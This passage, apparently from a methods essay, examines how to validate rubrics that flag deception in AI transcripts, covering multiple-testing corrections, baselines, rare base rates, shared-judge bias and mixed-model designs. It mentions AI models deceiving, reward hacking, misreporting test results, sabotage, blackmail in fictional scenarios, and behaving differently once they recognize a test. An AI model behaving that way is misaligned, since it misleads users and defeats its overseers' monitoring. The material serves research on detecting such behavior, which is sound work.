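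*An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations* (2023) argues against such corrections when comparing algorithms, because whether Holm finds a difference between two algorithms can depend on which others are in the study. A researcher can therefore manipulate the result by adding or removing competitors. The paper instead favors controlling the risk of error for each pair separately. This would avoid the instability, which is real, but it would not solve the 84% problem. For a rubric study, it is better to fix the family of tests before collecting data. Lin recommends stating the plan for multiple tests in advance and reporting it.

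The family of tests should match the claim. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups its tests "by their claims, not by convenience". Its main claim rested on 16 tests, of which seven were significant before Holm's correction and six afterward. The one that dropped out was a control in which the method was not supposed to find anything. In the invented study, "at least one item predicts deception" needs a family of 12 tests, and "at least one item predicts at least one outcome" needs all 36. "The total predicts deception" is a single test if the researcher named that outcome beforehand. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) treats each outcome as a separate family in its main experiment. This common choice limits the error rate only within each outcome. With three families at 5% each, the chance of at least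 one false positive can still be as high as 15%.

Preregistration still leaves some judgment in choosing which tests to correct together. Jonnalagadda's plan left the effects of the full note out of the corrected families because they were meant to repeat an earlier result. The two significant *p*-values were 0.001 for Opus and 0.013 for Qwen3. If the six models had formed one family, the Holm correction would have raised these to 0.006 and 0.065, and the Qwen3 result would no longer have been significant. Leaving it uncorrected is defensible because the earlier experiments had already shown an effect in the same direction for Qwen3, but readers should know that its significance depends on that choice.

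### When to leave the *p*-values uncorrected

Correcting for multiple tests makes researchers more likely to miss real effects. With 30 conditions and a true correlation of 0.50, a single test has about an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. A Bonferroni correction for 36 tests lowers that chance to below 40%. If the purpose is to decide which warning signs deserve a closer look, wrongly dropping a good one may do more harm than keeping a useless one for another round. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value and object only when researchers present its findings as confirmed.

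A non-significant result after correction doesn't establish that there is no effect, as *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* warns, but it is easy to misread it that way. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well assistants go beyond what users ask for, also has 36 tests, one for each pair among nine scores from 16 models. None of the correlations involving its "recovery" score survived Holm, and the paper presents this as the statistical version of its claim that recovery adds a different signal. But with 16 models, the first Holm limit requires a correlation of about 0.7, so recovery could be moderately related to every other score without any of those correlations surviving.

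Researchers running an exploratory rubric study can therefore skip the correction if they report all 36 correlations with their intervals, state how many scoring methods they tried, and call the best items candidates. They can use Benjamini-Hochberg to decide how many candidates to test further. The abstract could then read: "Of 36 correlations between items and outcomes, the strongest was 0.90, between item 7 and deception. We chose this item after seeing the data and have not tested it on new conditions."

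## Testing whether the rubric predicts behavior in ordinary use

A second set of prompts could show whether item 7's correlation with deception was luck. It still couldn't show which of two released models will deceive users more often, because nobody has instructed those models to deceive. A study that supports such a prediction has four features:

- The researcher fixes the rubric, the judge and the scoring method before seeing any outcomes.
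- Someone else measures the outcome, in different transcripts and without access to the rubric scores.
- The cases come from the ordinary range and played no part in building the rubric.
- The researcher compares the rubric's predictions with those of simpler predictors.

In the invented study, the researcher could record a predicted deception rate for each of the 20 released models before auditors measure the actual rates. The line through the six prompts predicts a rate of (8.5*x* − 2.5)% for a model with *x* warning signs, or 14.5% for a model with two. If the auditors find 1% for that model, the prediction is badly wrong, but the rubric may still rank the models correctly. The report should therefore give both the accuracy of the ranking and the size of the prediction errors.

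### What the rubric adds to a simpler predictor

A rubric can predict deception and still be unnecessary, if something cheaper predicts it equally well. Suppose that among released models the rubric score correlates with the deception rate at 0.46, and the error rate on a general-knowledge test correlates with it at 0.50. The two predictors correlate with each other at 0.70, because weaker models make more errors and also show more warning signs. The researcher scales all three measures to a standard deviation of 1 and fits a regression with both predictors. Their coefficients are

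$$\beta_{rubric} = \frac{0.46 - 0.50 \times 0.70}{1 - 0.70^2} = 0.216 \qquad \beta_{test} = \frac{0.50 - 0.46 \times 0.70}{1 - 0.70^2} = 0.349$$

and together they account for this share of the variance in deception:

$$R^2 = 0.216 \times 0.46 + 0.349 \times 0.50 = 0.27$$

The knowledge test alone accounts for 0.50², or 25%, of the variance. The rubric alone would account for 21%, but it adds only about 2 percentage points to the test's 25%. If the two predictors correlated at 0.20 instead of 0.70, the rubric would add 13.5 points.

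Adding a predictor never worsens a regression's fit to its own data. With 20 models, adding a column of random numbers to the regression on the knowledge test would raise *R*² by about 4 points on average, more than the 2 points the rubric added. The researcher should therefore fit both regressions on some models and compare their errors on others. Even a real gain is hard to detect with few models. Detecting the 13.5-point gain with 80% power would take about 42 models, and the 2-point gain about 250.

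The right baseline is whatever a user would rely on without the rubric. In a designed study, that could be the condition label. Someone who knows only that a transcript came from prompt D can already estimate a 62% chance that it contains a deceptive answer, and the rubric has to improve on that estimate to be useful within a condition. Among released models, the model's name can serve as the baseline if auditors have already measured how often that model deceives.

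Another baseline is a single question about the whole transcript. Huang and colleagues had four language models rate 50 emotional-support conversations for empathy from 1 to 10, without showing them the rubric. The average of these ratings correlated at 0.75 with the average of nine rubric items. Huang and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence that the rubric measures more than its judge's taste in style. But the single question also accounts for more than half of the variance in the nine-item score, so researchers still need to show that the nine items predict something the single question doesn't.

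### Three rubrics tested against separate outcomes

Few rubric studies have all four features, but three come close enough to be useful. None of them measures a safety outcome.

#### Emotional support

Huang and colleagues applied their rubric to ESConv, a public collection of real conversations in which one person supports another through a problem. The participants had rated these conversations themselves, so no judge model touched the outcome. For 65 conversations with valid ratings, the average of eight rubric items correlated with the participants' answers as follows:

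| Participants' rating | Spearman correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter's rating of the relevance of their own replies | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Seeker's rating of the supporter's relevance | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Seeker's rating of the supporter's empathy | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Fall in the intensity of the seeker's emotion | 0.06 | not given |

Spearman's correlation compares ranks, while Kendall's tau counts how many pairs of conversations the two measures put in the same order. Tau is normally somewhat lower. Between judge models scoring these conversations, for example, tau was 0.60 to 0.67 and Spearman's correlation was 0.75 to 0.85. The gap was much larger for the participants' ratings because most of these were 4 or 5 out of 5. Huang and colleagues used a shortcut formula for Spearman's correlation that is inaccurate when many ratings tie, and they acknowledge that the 0.40 is largely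 due to those ties.

They also point out that people typically agree with each other at only 0.3 to 0.5 about conversations like these. That is a fair defense of the rubric's 0.40 correlation with supporters' opinions of their own work, but not of its 0.17 correlation with the empathy seekers felt or its 0.06 correlation with whether they felt better. With 65 conversations, the 95% interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.08 to 0.40, so the rubric may not track the empathy seekers felt at all. Feeling better depends on much besides the conversation, which would weaken the last correlation even for a perfect rubric. But someone who had seen only the agreement of 0.75 to 0.85 between judges would have expected much higher correlations.

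#### Long biology tasks

In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 24 research questions and raw data on how cells are arranged in tissue. A program checked each final answer against a known solution. Separately, four judge models scored 792 runs using rubrics that listed the key decisions in each analysis.

The judges' scores correlated with one another at 0.93 on average, but their average score correlated at only 0.24 with whether the run reached the right answer. The area under the curve (AUC) for the same data looks better, at 0.79. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

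The two figures are compatible because only 47 of the 792 runs (5.9%) succeeded. When nearly every run has the same outcome, even a good score can't correlate strongly with it. If scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.79 implies a correlation of about 0.26 at this success rate, but would imply about 0.50 if half the runs had succeeded. A designed study that makes about half its transcripts deceptive therefore gets a higher correlation, even if the score is no better at telling transcripts apart.

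The judges' average score correlated at 0.36 with how often a model solved a given question over repeated attempts. The correlation was still 0.34 after Diks and colleagues removed differences between questions, so the rubric did not just distinguish easy questions from hard ones.

The rubric was much worse at comparing models. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 each solved 8 of 72 runs with the same software, but their average rubric scores were 46.5% and about 63%, respectively. Grok 4.20 solved five runs and GPT-5.4 solved four, yet Grok's rubric score was more than 20 points lower. All four judges ranked the models in broadly the same order, so adding judges would not have fixed this. The rubrics may partly reward a style of working. They may also credit good partial work that the pass/fail check ignores, as Diks and colleagues intended.

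A companion study, *scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found nearly the same pattern on 21 questions about single-cell data. Of 1,068 runs, 11.7% succeeded. The rubric's correlation with success was 0.29 and its AUC was 0.77. In both studies, the researchers wrote the rubrics after reading runs from several model families, and the judges scored the same runs that produced the outcomes. A test on new questions might therefore give weaker results.

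#### Feedback in the operating room

*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring added prediction. It used 4,210 remarks that senior surgeons made to trainees during robot-assisted operations. GPT-4o rated the text of each remark from 1 to 5 on six items, including urgency, clarity and encouragement. Human annotators had separately recorded what happened after each remark, including whether the trainee changed what they were doing.

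The six ratings predicted that change with an AUC of 0.75. An older scheme, in which experts sorted remarks into categories by content, reached 0.70. Adding the ratings to the older scheme raised its AUC to 0.78, a gain of 0.082 (95% interval 0.067 to 0.096). The interval is probably too narrow, since the remarks came from only about 32 operations. But when Kocielnik and colleagues tested predictions only on operations left out of training, the AUCs changed by at most 0.012.

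Two of the six items predicted less behavioral change. Each additional point for encouragement went with a 12% lower rate of change, and each additional point for prompting reflection with a 28% lower rate. Both make sense, because praise usually means the trainee should carry on. But adding the six items into one total would have mixed predictors that work in opposite directions. A safety rubric could have the same problem if one of its warning signs, such as vagueness, were more common in careful models.

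When two other models scored the remarks, the AUCs were almost the same (0.73 for both, against 0.74 for GPT-4o in the same comparison), although their individual scores agreed only moderately with GPT-4o's. The biology judges, by contrast, agreed almost perfectly, but their scores were weak predictors.

The study has two limitations that also apply to safety rubrics. First, GPT-4o proposed the items after reading definitions of the outcomes and a sample of the same remarks, though it did not see the outcomes themselves, so the results may not hold at another hospital. Second, the rubric did worst on the rarest outcome, disapproval voiced by senior surgeons, which followed only 85 remarks (2%). For that outcome, the AUC was 0.60 and the gain over the expert categories was indistinguishable from zero.

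These methods apply directly to safety, but the numerical results don't, because a deceptive model may deliberately produce text that looks honest. Neither a surgeon's remark nor a failed analysis is designed to do that.

### Capability as a baseline

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argued that many safety benchmarks mostly measured general capability. They combined each model's scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then correlated it with safety scores. Across 22 chat models, the correlation was 0.80 for a set of ethics questions and 0.77 for SafetyBench. It was −0.86 for WMDP, which tests for hazardous knowledge, so more capable models tended to score as less safe. Some tests had little relation to capability, including two bias tests (0.18 and 0.29) and a test of direct harmful requests (0.08).

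Those models are now old, and later work on AI agents found more mixed results. Wang and colleagues tested how well models recognize unsafe records of an agent's actions. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged over unsafe and harmless records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Accuracy on harmless records alone correlated at only 0.16, although it had correlated at 0.85 across the first nine models. Whether a safety test tracks capability can therefore depend on the scoring rule and on which models the researcher includes.

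Wang and colleagues also tested whether three safety benchmarks predicted success on customer-service tasks after adjusting for capability, the kind of comparison a rubric study needs. Capability correlated with success at 0.60, but after the adjustment, none of the benchmarks had a detectable relation to success. With 19 models, though, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so the benchmarks might still improve predictions of success.

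The strongest remaining correlation, 0.72, was between refusing harmful tasks as an agent and resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation shows that two measures of one behavior agree, not that either predicts a different behavior. In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak documents, the more capable models behaved worse (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety). Researchers therefore can't assume that capability makes models safer, and should include it in the regression and estimate the sign of its effect from the data.

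The choice of outcome also matters, because a rubric that predicts one "honesty" benchmark may well fail to predict another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same capability label tended to rank models alike, while those with the same safety label did not. The paper doesn't attribute this to poor design, since a concept such as safety may have many separate parts.

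### Other models as a baseline

Models tend to misbehave in the same situations, so a researcher can often predict where one model will fail without examining it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with 12 models and nine evaluations of behaviors such as sycophancy, reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and lying under pressure. They measured each model's rate of a behavior in many situations, then tried different methods of predicting which situations would produce the highest rates. They chose each method's settings on one part of the data and tested the method once on another.

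| What the prediction is based on | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average behavior of the other models | 0.53 |

The models' accounts of themselves were no better than their accounts of AI agents in general. A researcher who reported only the 0.24 might have concluded that models have some knowledge of themselves, but the comparison in the third row removes the support for that conclusion. A rubric needs the same check. If its scores correlate at 0.40 with a model's deception rate across situations, but other models' average deception rates correlate with that model's rate at 0.53, the rubric may only have identified situations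 in which models generally deceive more.

How much remains for a rubric to explain varies a lot. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of behavior that is specific to a model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{others}}{c}\right)^2$$

where *r*ₒₜₕₑᵣₛ is the correlation with other models' average behavior and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows. If these are 0.60 and 0.90, the share is 56%. In their data it ranged from about 4% for accuracy on knowledge questions to about 97% for whether agents broke company policy. On the policy test, other models' behavior predicted nothing (−0.09), so a rubric would have had plenty to add.

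This baseline can't help a buyer choose between two models, because the average of the other models' scores is nearly the same for both. The researcher can instead predict from the new model's results on other tests. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a new model's benchmark scores from older models' results and a few of the new model's own scores. With 34 older models to learn from, the median error for GPT-4.1 was 7.3 points using one of its scores and 2.4 points using ten. If a method like this can also predict rubric scores, running the rubric on a new model adds little.

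### Forecasts checked after release

The best evidence on predicting behavior in real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, deleted the model's last reply, and had the unreleased model write a new one. A grading model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as an addition to the company's existing safety tests.

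Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, though they had updated their software after the model's release. Across this release and two earlier ones that they analyzed retrospectively, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehavior are thousands of times as common as others, and a forecast can score high just by getting right which ones are common. Williams and colleagues therefore compared their method with the simplest forecast, that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and its average accuracy was not significantly better (*p* = 0.66). It did better where behavior had changed, and was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or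 fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

OpenAI also tests models on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The results are relevant to designed conditions because these difficult prompts poorly predicted changes in everyday behavior. Among categories whose misbehavior rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. The simulation, which used a random sample of ordinary conversations, was right 92% of the time on the same categories.

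One forecast badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated software and the real product, and estimate that a perfect copy of the product would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

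The study also used the same model to grade the simulated and the real replies. The study's forecasts are therefore about what that grader would find, which is not quite the same as what the models did.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The correlation between predicted and real rates across categories and models fell to 0.65. Within each category, the predicted ranking of five OpenAI models correlated with their ranking in real use at 0.57 on average. The predictions were much worse for misbehavior connected with tools and long tasks, which WildChat hardly contains.

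Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 11 models from several companies by how often a judge found any misbehavior in their WildChat replies. The ranking correlated at 0.97 with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. This could mean that everyday conversations reveal dangerous tendencies, or that both methods mostly measure general quality, such as following instructions and admitting uncertainty. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right, and neither ranking measures outcomes in real use.

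These studies predict a behavior by measuring the same behavior in advance, whereas a rubric predicts it from warning signs, but their design would work for a rubric too. A developer could score the simulated replies on all 12 warning signs before release, measure deception in real conversations afterward, and check whether the scores predict it better than the previous model's deception rate does. The simulated replies also have an advantage over traditional tests, which a model may recognize as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. Rubric scores from traditional tests may therefore show only how a model behaves when it can tell it is being tested.

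### When one transcript in 100 is deceptive

A rubric that ranks transcripts well can still raise mostly false alarms, because honest transcripts vastly outnumber deceptive ones. Suppose a company collects 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 (1%) contain a deceptive answer. The rubric flags 80% of the deceptive transcripts and 5% of the honest ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
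| Deceptive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms (14%) are correct. If the scores follow bell curves, this rubric has an AUC of about 0.96, far better than any of the rubrics above. In a designed study where half the transcripts were deceptive, 94% of its alarms would be correct. The rubric would have to flag fewer than 0.8% of the company's honest transcripts for most of its alarms there to be correct.

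A small study can't establish a rate that low. If a rubric flags none of 150 honest transcripts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%. At that rate, the company would get 198 false alarms along with its 80 true ones.

Whether 14% is good enough depends on the use. A reviewer can find 80 of the 100 deceptive transcripts by reading the 575 flagged ones, which are less than 6% of the total. But an automatic system that blocked every flagged reply would be wrong six times out of seven. The biology rubrics show a similar concentration in real data. Among runs in the top tenth of rubric scores, 34% succeeded in the spatial study and 44% in the single-cell study, compared with 5.9% and 11.7% of all runs.

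Common summary figures can hide all this. A rule that calls every transcript honest is 99% accurate here but detects no deception. The F1 score combines the share of deceptive transcripts that a method finds with the share of its alarms that are right. It avoids that problem, but it depends on the base rate. Wang and colleagues point out that on their test of agent records, where 52.7% were unsafe, answering "unsafe" every time earns an F1 of 0.69. That beat five of 21 real models, all of which could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. The useful rubric in the table has an F1 of only 0.24 because deception is much rarer there. A report should give the base rate and the counts in all four cells so readers can calculate any summary they need.

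### When the behavior is too rare to observe

Some behaviors are too rare or too harmful for researchers to wait for enough examples. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a behavior has to occur about three times in 100,000 transcripts for a sample of that size to have a 95% chance of including even one example, and one example can't validate a rubric. If a rubric is meant to detect an AI agent sabotaging its developer's work, requiring validation in ordinary use may mean the rubric can never be used. This objection is sound for the worst outcomes, but researchers have several ways to reduce the problem.

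If sabotage doesn't occur in ordinary use, researchers can validate the rubric on a milder behavior that does, such as overstating how well a software test went. The result applies to sabotage only if the same warning signs precede both behaviors, and researchers can't test that assumption with data on the milder behavior alone.

Researchers can also oversample the conversations where the behavior is most likely and then correct for the oversampling, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Suppose experts read the 1,000 highest-scoring transcripts out of 100,000, plus a random 1,000 of the other 99,000. They find 40 deceptive transcripts in the first group and one in the second. Each transcript in the second group represents 99, so the estimated total is 40 + 99 = 139, of which the rubric's top 1,000 contained 29%. But with only one case in the random group, the true number of missed deceptive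 transcripts could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to about 550, so the rubric might have caught anywhere from 7% to 93% of the total. Reading only the high-scoring transcripts would not have revealed this uncertainty, and reducing it requires a large random group.

Designed conditions can supply the one quantity that ordinary transcripts can't, which is how often the rubric catches the behavior when it occurs. The share of alarms that are right is

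$$\frac{\text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{share of all transcripts flagged}}$$

Researchers can measure how often a rubric flags ordinary transcripts without knowing any outcomes. Suppose it flags 0.5% of them, and the researchers think the behavior occurs in at most one in 10,000. Even if the rubric catches every case, at most 2% of the flagged transcripts can contain the behavior. If it catches 80% of cases, as it does in model organisms, the limit falls to 1.6%, or about one in 60.

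The 80% catch rate is the least reliable number in the calculation, because models that nobody prompted to deceive may do it less obviously. If the rubric catches only 20% of natural cases, at most one alarm in 250 is correct. Researchers can narrow the gap between prompted and natural deception by building subtler model organisms. They should report how the catch rate falls as the deception gets subtler, instead of only the rate for the most blatant prompt.

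## How the faults combine, and a design that separates them

A study can have several of these faults at once, and their effects don't simply add up. The following invented model describes single transcripts and a rubric that is almost useless in ordinary use:

$$x = T + J + e \qquad\qquad y = 0.25\,T + J + f$$

*x* is the rubric score and *y* is the outcome score. *T* is the trait the rubric should measure, in this case the model's inclination to deceive. *J* is the judge's impression of the transcript, and *e* and *f* are everything else that affects *x* and *y*, respectively. These four parts are unrelated to one another. *T*, *J* and *e* have variances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and *f* has a variance of 0.675, so *x* and *y* each have a variance of 1.

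If one judge produces both scores, *J* is the same in both. If two judges produce them, each score has its own *J*, and the two are independent with the same variance.

### Four correlations for single transcripts

With separate judges, only the trait connects the two scores. Their covariance is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, and since both variances are 1, their correlation is also 0.10. A shared judge adds the variance of *J* to the covariance and raises the correlation to 0.40.

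Suppose extreme prompts raise the variance of the trait ninefold, to 3.6. The variance of *x* becomes 3.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 4.2, and that of *y* becomes 0.25² × 3.6 + 0.3 + 0.675 = 1.2.

| Transcripts | Judges | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary range | Separate | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary range | Shared | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Extreme prompts | Separate | 0.25 × 3.6 = 0.90 | 0.90/√(4.2 × 1.2) = 0.40 |
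| Extreme prompts | Shared | 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20 | 1.20/√(4.2 × 1.2) = 0.53 |

Either fault alone raises the correlation from 0.10 to 0.40, so a reader who sees only the 0.40 can't tell which fault caused it. Together they raise it to 0.53, less than the 0.70 that adding the two increases would give, because the extra trait variance means the judge's impression accounts for only 7% of the variance in *x* instead of 30%.

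Correcting for range doesn't recover the true figure either. With a spread ratio of √4.2, or about 2.05, the range formula reduces 0.40 to 0.21 and 0.53 to 0.29, but the ordinary correlation with separate judges is 0.10. The formula assumes that the researcher selected transcripts by their scores, but here the prompts changed the trait.

### What averaging does to them

Suppose that 3.2 of the 3.6 units of trait variance lie between conditions, and the other 0.4 lies between transcripts from the same condition. The researcher averages 50 transcripts per condition. This leaves the differences between conditions unchanged and divides the variation within them by 50, so the averages have variances of 3.2 + 1/50 = 3.22 for *x* and 0.2 + 1/50 = 0.22 for *y*. Their correlations are

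$$r_{shared} = \frac{0.8 + 0.40/50}{\sqrt{3.22 \times 0.22}} = 0.96 \qquad r_{separate} = \frac{0.8 + 0.10/50}{\sqrt{3.22 \times 0.22}} = 0.95$$

The rubric hasn't improved, since it still correlates with the outcome at 0.10 among transcripts from the same condition if the judges are separate. The trait accounts for 2.5% of the variance in *y* among ordinary transcripts and 19% among transcripts from extreme prompts, but about 91% of the variance in the averages, because averaging removes nearly all the other variance.

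Using separate judges barely changes the result for the same reason. The shared impression contributes only 0.3/50 = 0.006 to a covariance of 0.808, so the result falls from 0.96 to 0.95. Sharing a judge still quadruples the correlation among single transcripts in the ordinary range, so a researcher who compares only the averages may wrongly conclude that it does no harm.

The swap has a larger effect if the impression varies by condition, as when a prompt makes every reply curt. If all 0.3 units of *J* lay between conditions, the correlation of averages would be 0.82 with a shared judge and 0.60 with separate ones.

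Swapping judges is also more informative among ordinary models. Suppose that only 0.05 of the 0.4 units of ordinary trait variance lies between models, and the impression again varies from transcript to transcript. Averages over 50 transcripts then correlate at 0.51 when the judge is shared and 0.36 when the judges are separate. Researchers should therefore test judge swaps on conditions that differ about as much as the models people will score with the rubric.

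Published studies show the same stability in averages. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of training methods that protect a model's character, compared several judges' scores for how strongly models expressed a trait. Averaged over each experimental arm, the scores correlated at 0.991 to 0.997 across judge models, although some judges scored up to 11 points higher than others. The paper therefore makes every comparison within a single judge, which removes constant differences in strictness but not a bias that all the judges share.

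Contreras found that the correlation between human and judge ratings of single replies ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait. For guardedness, averaging by model raised the correlation from 0.60 to 0.78. Contreras notes that this comparison used 300 replies drawn equally from the low, middle and high end of the judges' ratings, which widened the range. With the judges' ratings of all 2,500 replies, the correlation across models was 0.63. Part of the drop from 0.78 may be because people and judges no longer rated exactly the same replies.

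### A design in which the explanations disagree

A better study needs conditions in which these explanations predict different results. Consider an invented study of coding models that run software tests and then report the results. It uses 24 system prompts with each of five base models, so it has 120 conditions:

- Twelve prompts are ordinary, of the kind that companies write for their own products. The other 12 put increasing pressure on the model to misreport, in small steps.
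- Each ordinary prompt gets 20 transcripts per base model and each designed prompt gets 10, for a total of 1,800.
- Three judges from different providers score the rubric on every transcript, which makes the judges "crossed" with the conditions.
- A program compares each report with the test log to decide whether the model misreported. On a random 300 transcripts, the three judges also score deception themselves.
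- The researcher sets aside eight prompts, four of each kind, and one base model until the rubric and the analysis are final.

Diks and colleagues used two of these features in their biology study: crossed judges and a program that checked the answers. They could therefore see that the judges agreed closely on the rubric scores, and that the scores helped predict success but couldn't replace the program's check.

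If the log leaves some cases unresolved, it helps to measure a second outcome with different prompts and a different grader. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested an alarm based on a model's internal activity during training. It fitted the alarm to one measure of misbehavior, then compared the alarm's output with a separate safety score on 468 held-out checkpoints (saved stages of training). The two measures used different prompts and different graders, so a quirk of one set of questions or one grader probably doesn't explain their agreement.

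The table gives the pattern that each explanation would produce in the coding study.

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| The rubric works in ordinary use | Scores predict the log-based outcome among the ordinary conditions |
| Extreme prompts raised the correlation | The slope is similar for both kinds of prompt, but the correlation is much lower for ordinary ones |
| The prompts changed scores and behavior separately | Averages correlate across designed prompts, but scores predict little within a condition |
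| The judge's impression entered both scores | Scores predict a judge's verdicts much better than they predict the log, above all for the same judge |
| One base model produced the result | The relation disappears when the researcher leaves that model out |
| The researcher picked a lucky item | The relation shrinks in the reserved conditions |

These patterns can occur together, and noisy rubric scores can also produce a weak correlation within conditions. The researcher therefore needs to estimate the size of each pattern, not just check which ones are present.

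The reserved conditions allow three checks. Thirty-two combine a new prompt with a familiar base model, 16 combine a familiar prompt with the new base model, and eight are new in both respects. If the rubric predicts well in the first group and badly in the second, it generalizes to new prompts but may not to new models. Because only one model is reserved, a good result in the second group is encouraging but can't establish that the rubric works for models in general.

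### The mixed model

In this design, the mixed model needs separate terms for prompts, base models and their pairings, because transcripts can share any of these. For transcript *t* from prompt *c* and base model *m*, let *B* be the average rubric score in that condition, measured from the average across ordinary conditions. Let *W* be the transcript's own score minus its condition's average, and let *D* be 1 for a designed prompt and 0 for an ordinary one. Then

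$$y_{cmt} = \beta_0 + \beta_B B_{cm} + \beta_W W_{cmt} + \beta_D D_c + \beta_X D_c B_{cm} + u_c + v_m + w_{cm} + \varepsilon_{cmt}$$

In words, the outcome depends on the condition's average score, how far the transcript's score is from that average, whether the prompt was designed, and remaining differences between prompts, models, prompt-model pairs and individual transcripts.

| Term | What it estimates |
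|---|---|
| β₀ | The outcome in a typical ordinary condition |
| β_B | The change in outcome per extra warning sign, from one ordinary condition to another |
| β_W | The same change, from one transcript to another in the same condition |
| β_D | How much more misbehavior designed prompts cause than the rubric score predicts |
| β_X | How much steeper the line is among designed prompts |
| *u*, *v*, *w* | Variation between prompts, base models and pairings that the rubric doesn't explain |
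| ε | Remaining variation between transcripts |

If β_D and β_X are both close to zero, the designed and ordinary conditions lie on nearly the same line, and the designed ones are better evidence about ordinary use. If either is large, the researcher should rely on the ordinary conditions. When the outcome is either present or absent, the logistic version of the model keeps predicted probabilities between 0% and 100%.

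The slopes between and within conditions can differ even when the trait has the same effect in both. In the model at the start of this section, the slope between the extreme conditions is 0.25. With separate judges, the slope within conditions is only 0.10, because the trait makes up 40% of the rubric's variance there and noise in the rest flattens the slope to 0.25 × 0.4. With a shared judge, the slope within conditions rises to 0.40, while the slope between them stays at 0.25. A within-condition slope that falls sharply when the log replaces the judge's verdicts is therefore a good sign of shared-judge variance.

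Treating *u* as random means the claim covers new prompts of the same kind. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the US standards agency's guidance on statistical models for AI tests, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of such questions. The same results can separate two models on the first measure but not the second. Five base models are too few to estimate *v* well, so the researcher should estimate a separate baseline for each, report each model's slope, and limit the main claim to those five.

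A second equation describes the rubric scores themselves, with *k* for the judge:

$$x_{cmtk} = \mu + a_{cm} + d_{cmt} + s_k + h_{cmk} + e_{cmtk}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *a* is the real difference between conditions, *d* is the real difference between transcripts, *s* is the judge's general strictness, *h* is that judge's particular strictness toward one condition, and *e* is the remaining error. If every judge scores every condition, *s* cancels out of all comparisons. Collecting more transcripts reduces the effect of *d* and *e*, but not of *h*, because a judge that scores one condition's style harshly will do so in every transcript.

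Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out what this means for benchmarks. With one judge, the reliability of comparisons between AI systems can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_h^2}$$

however many test items the researcher adds. Anand estimated this ceiling from about 350,000 judgments. On questions from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, it was 0.80 for a panel of six current judge models, and 0.60 after Anand added three others, including an old model and a deliberately weak one. On questions from three other sets, the six current judges gave ceilings between 0.83 and 0.93. Anand concludes that a reliability figure has no definite meaning until the researcher states which judges it covers.

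### Choosing the numbers by simulation

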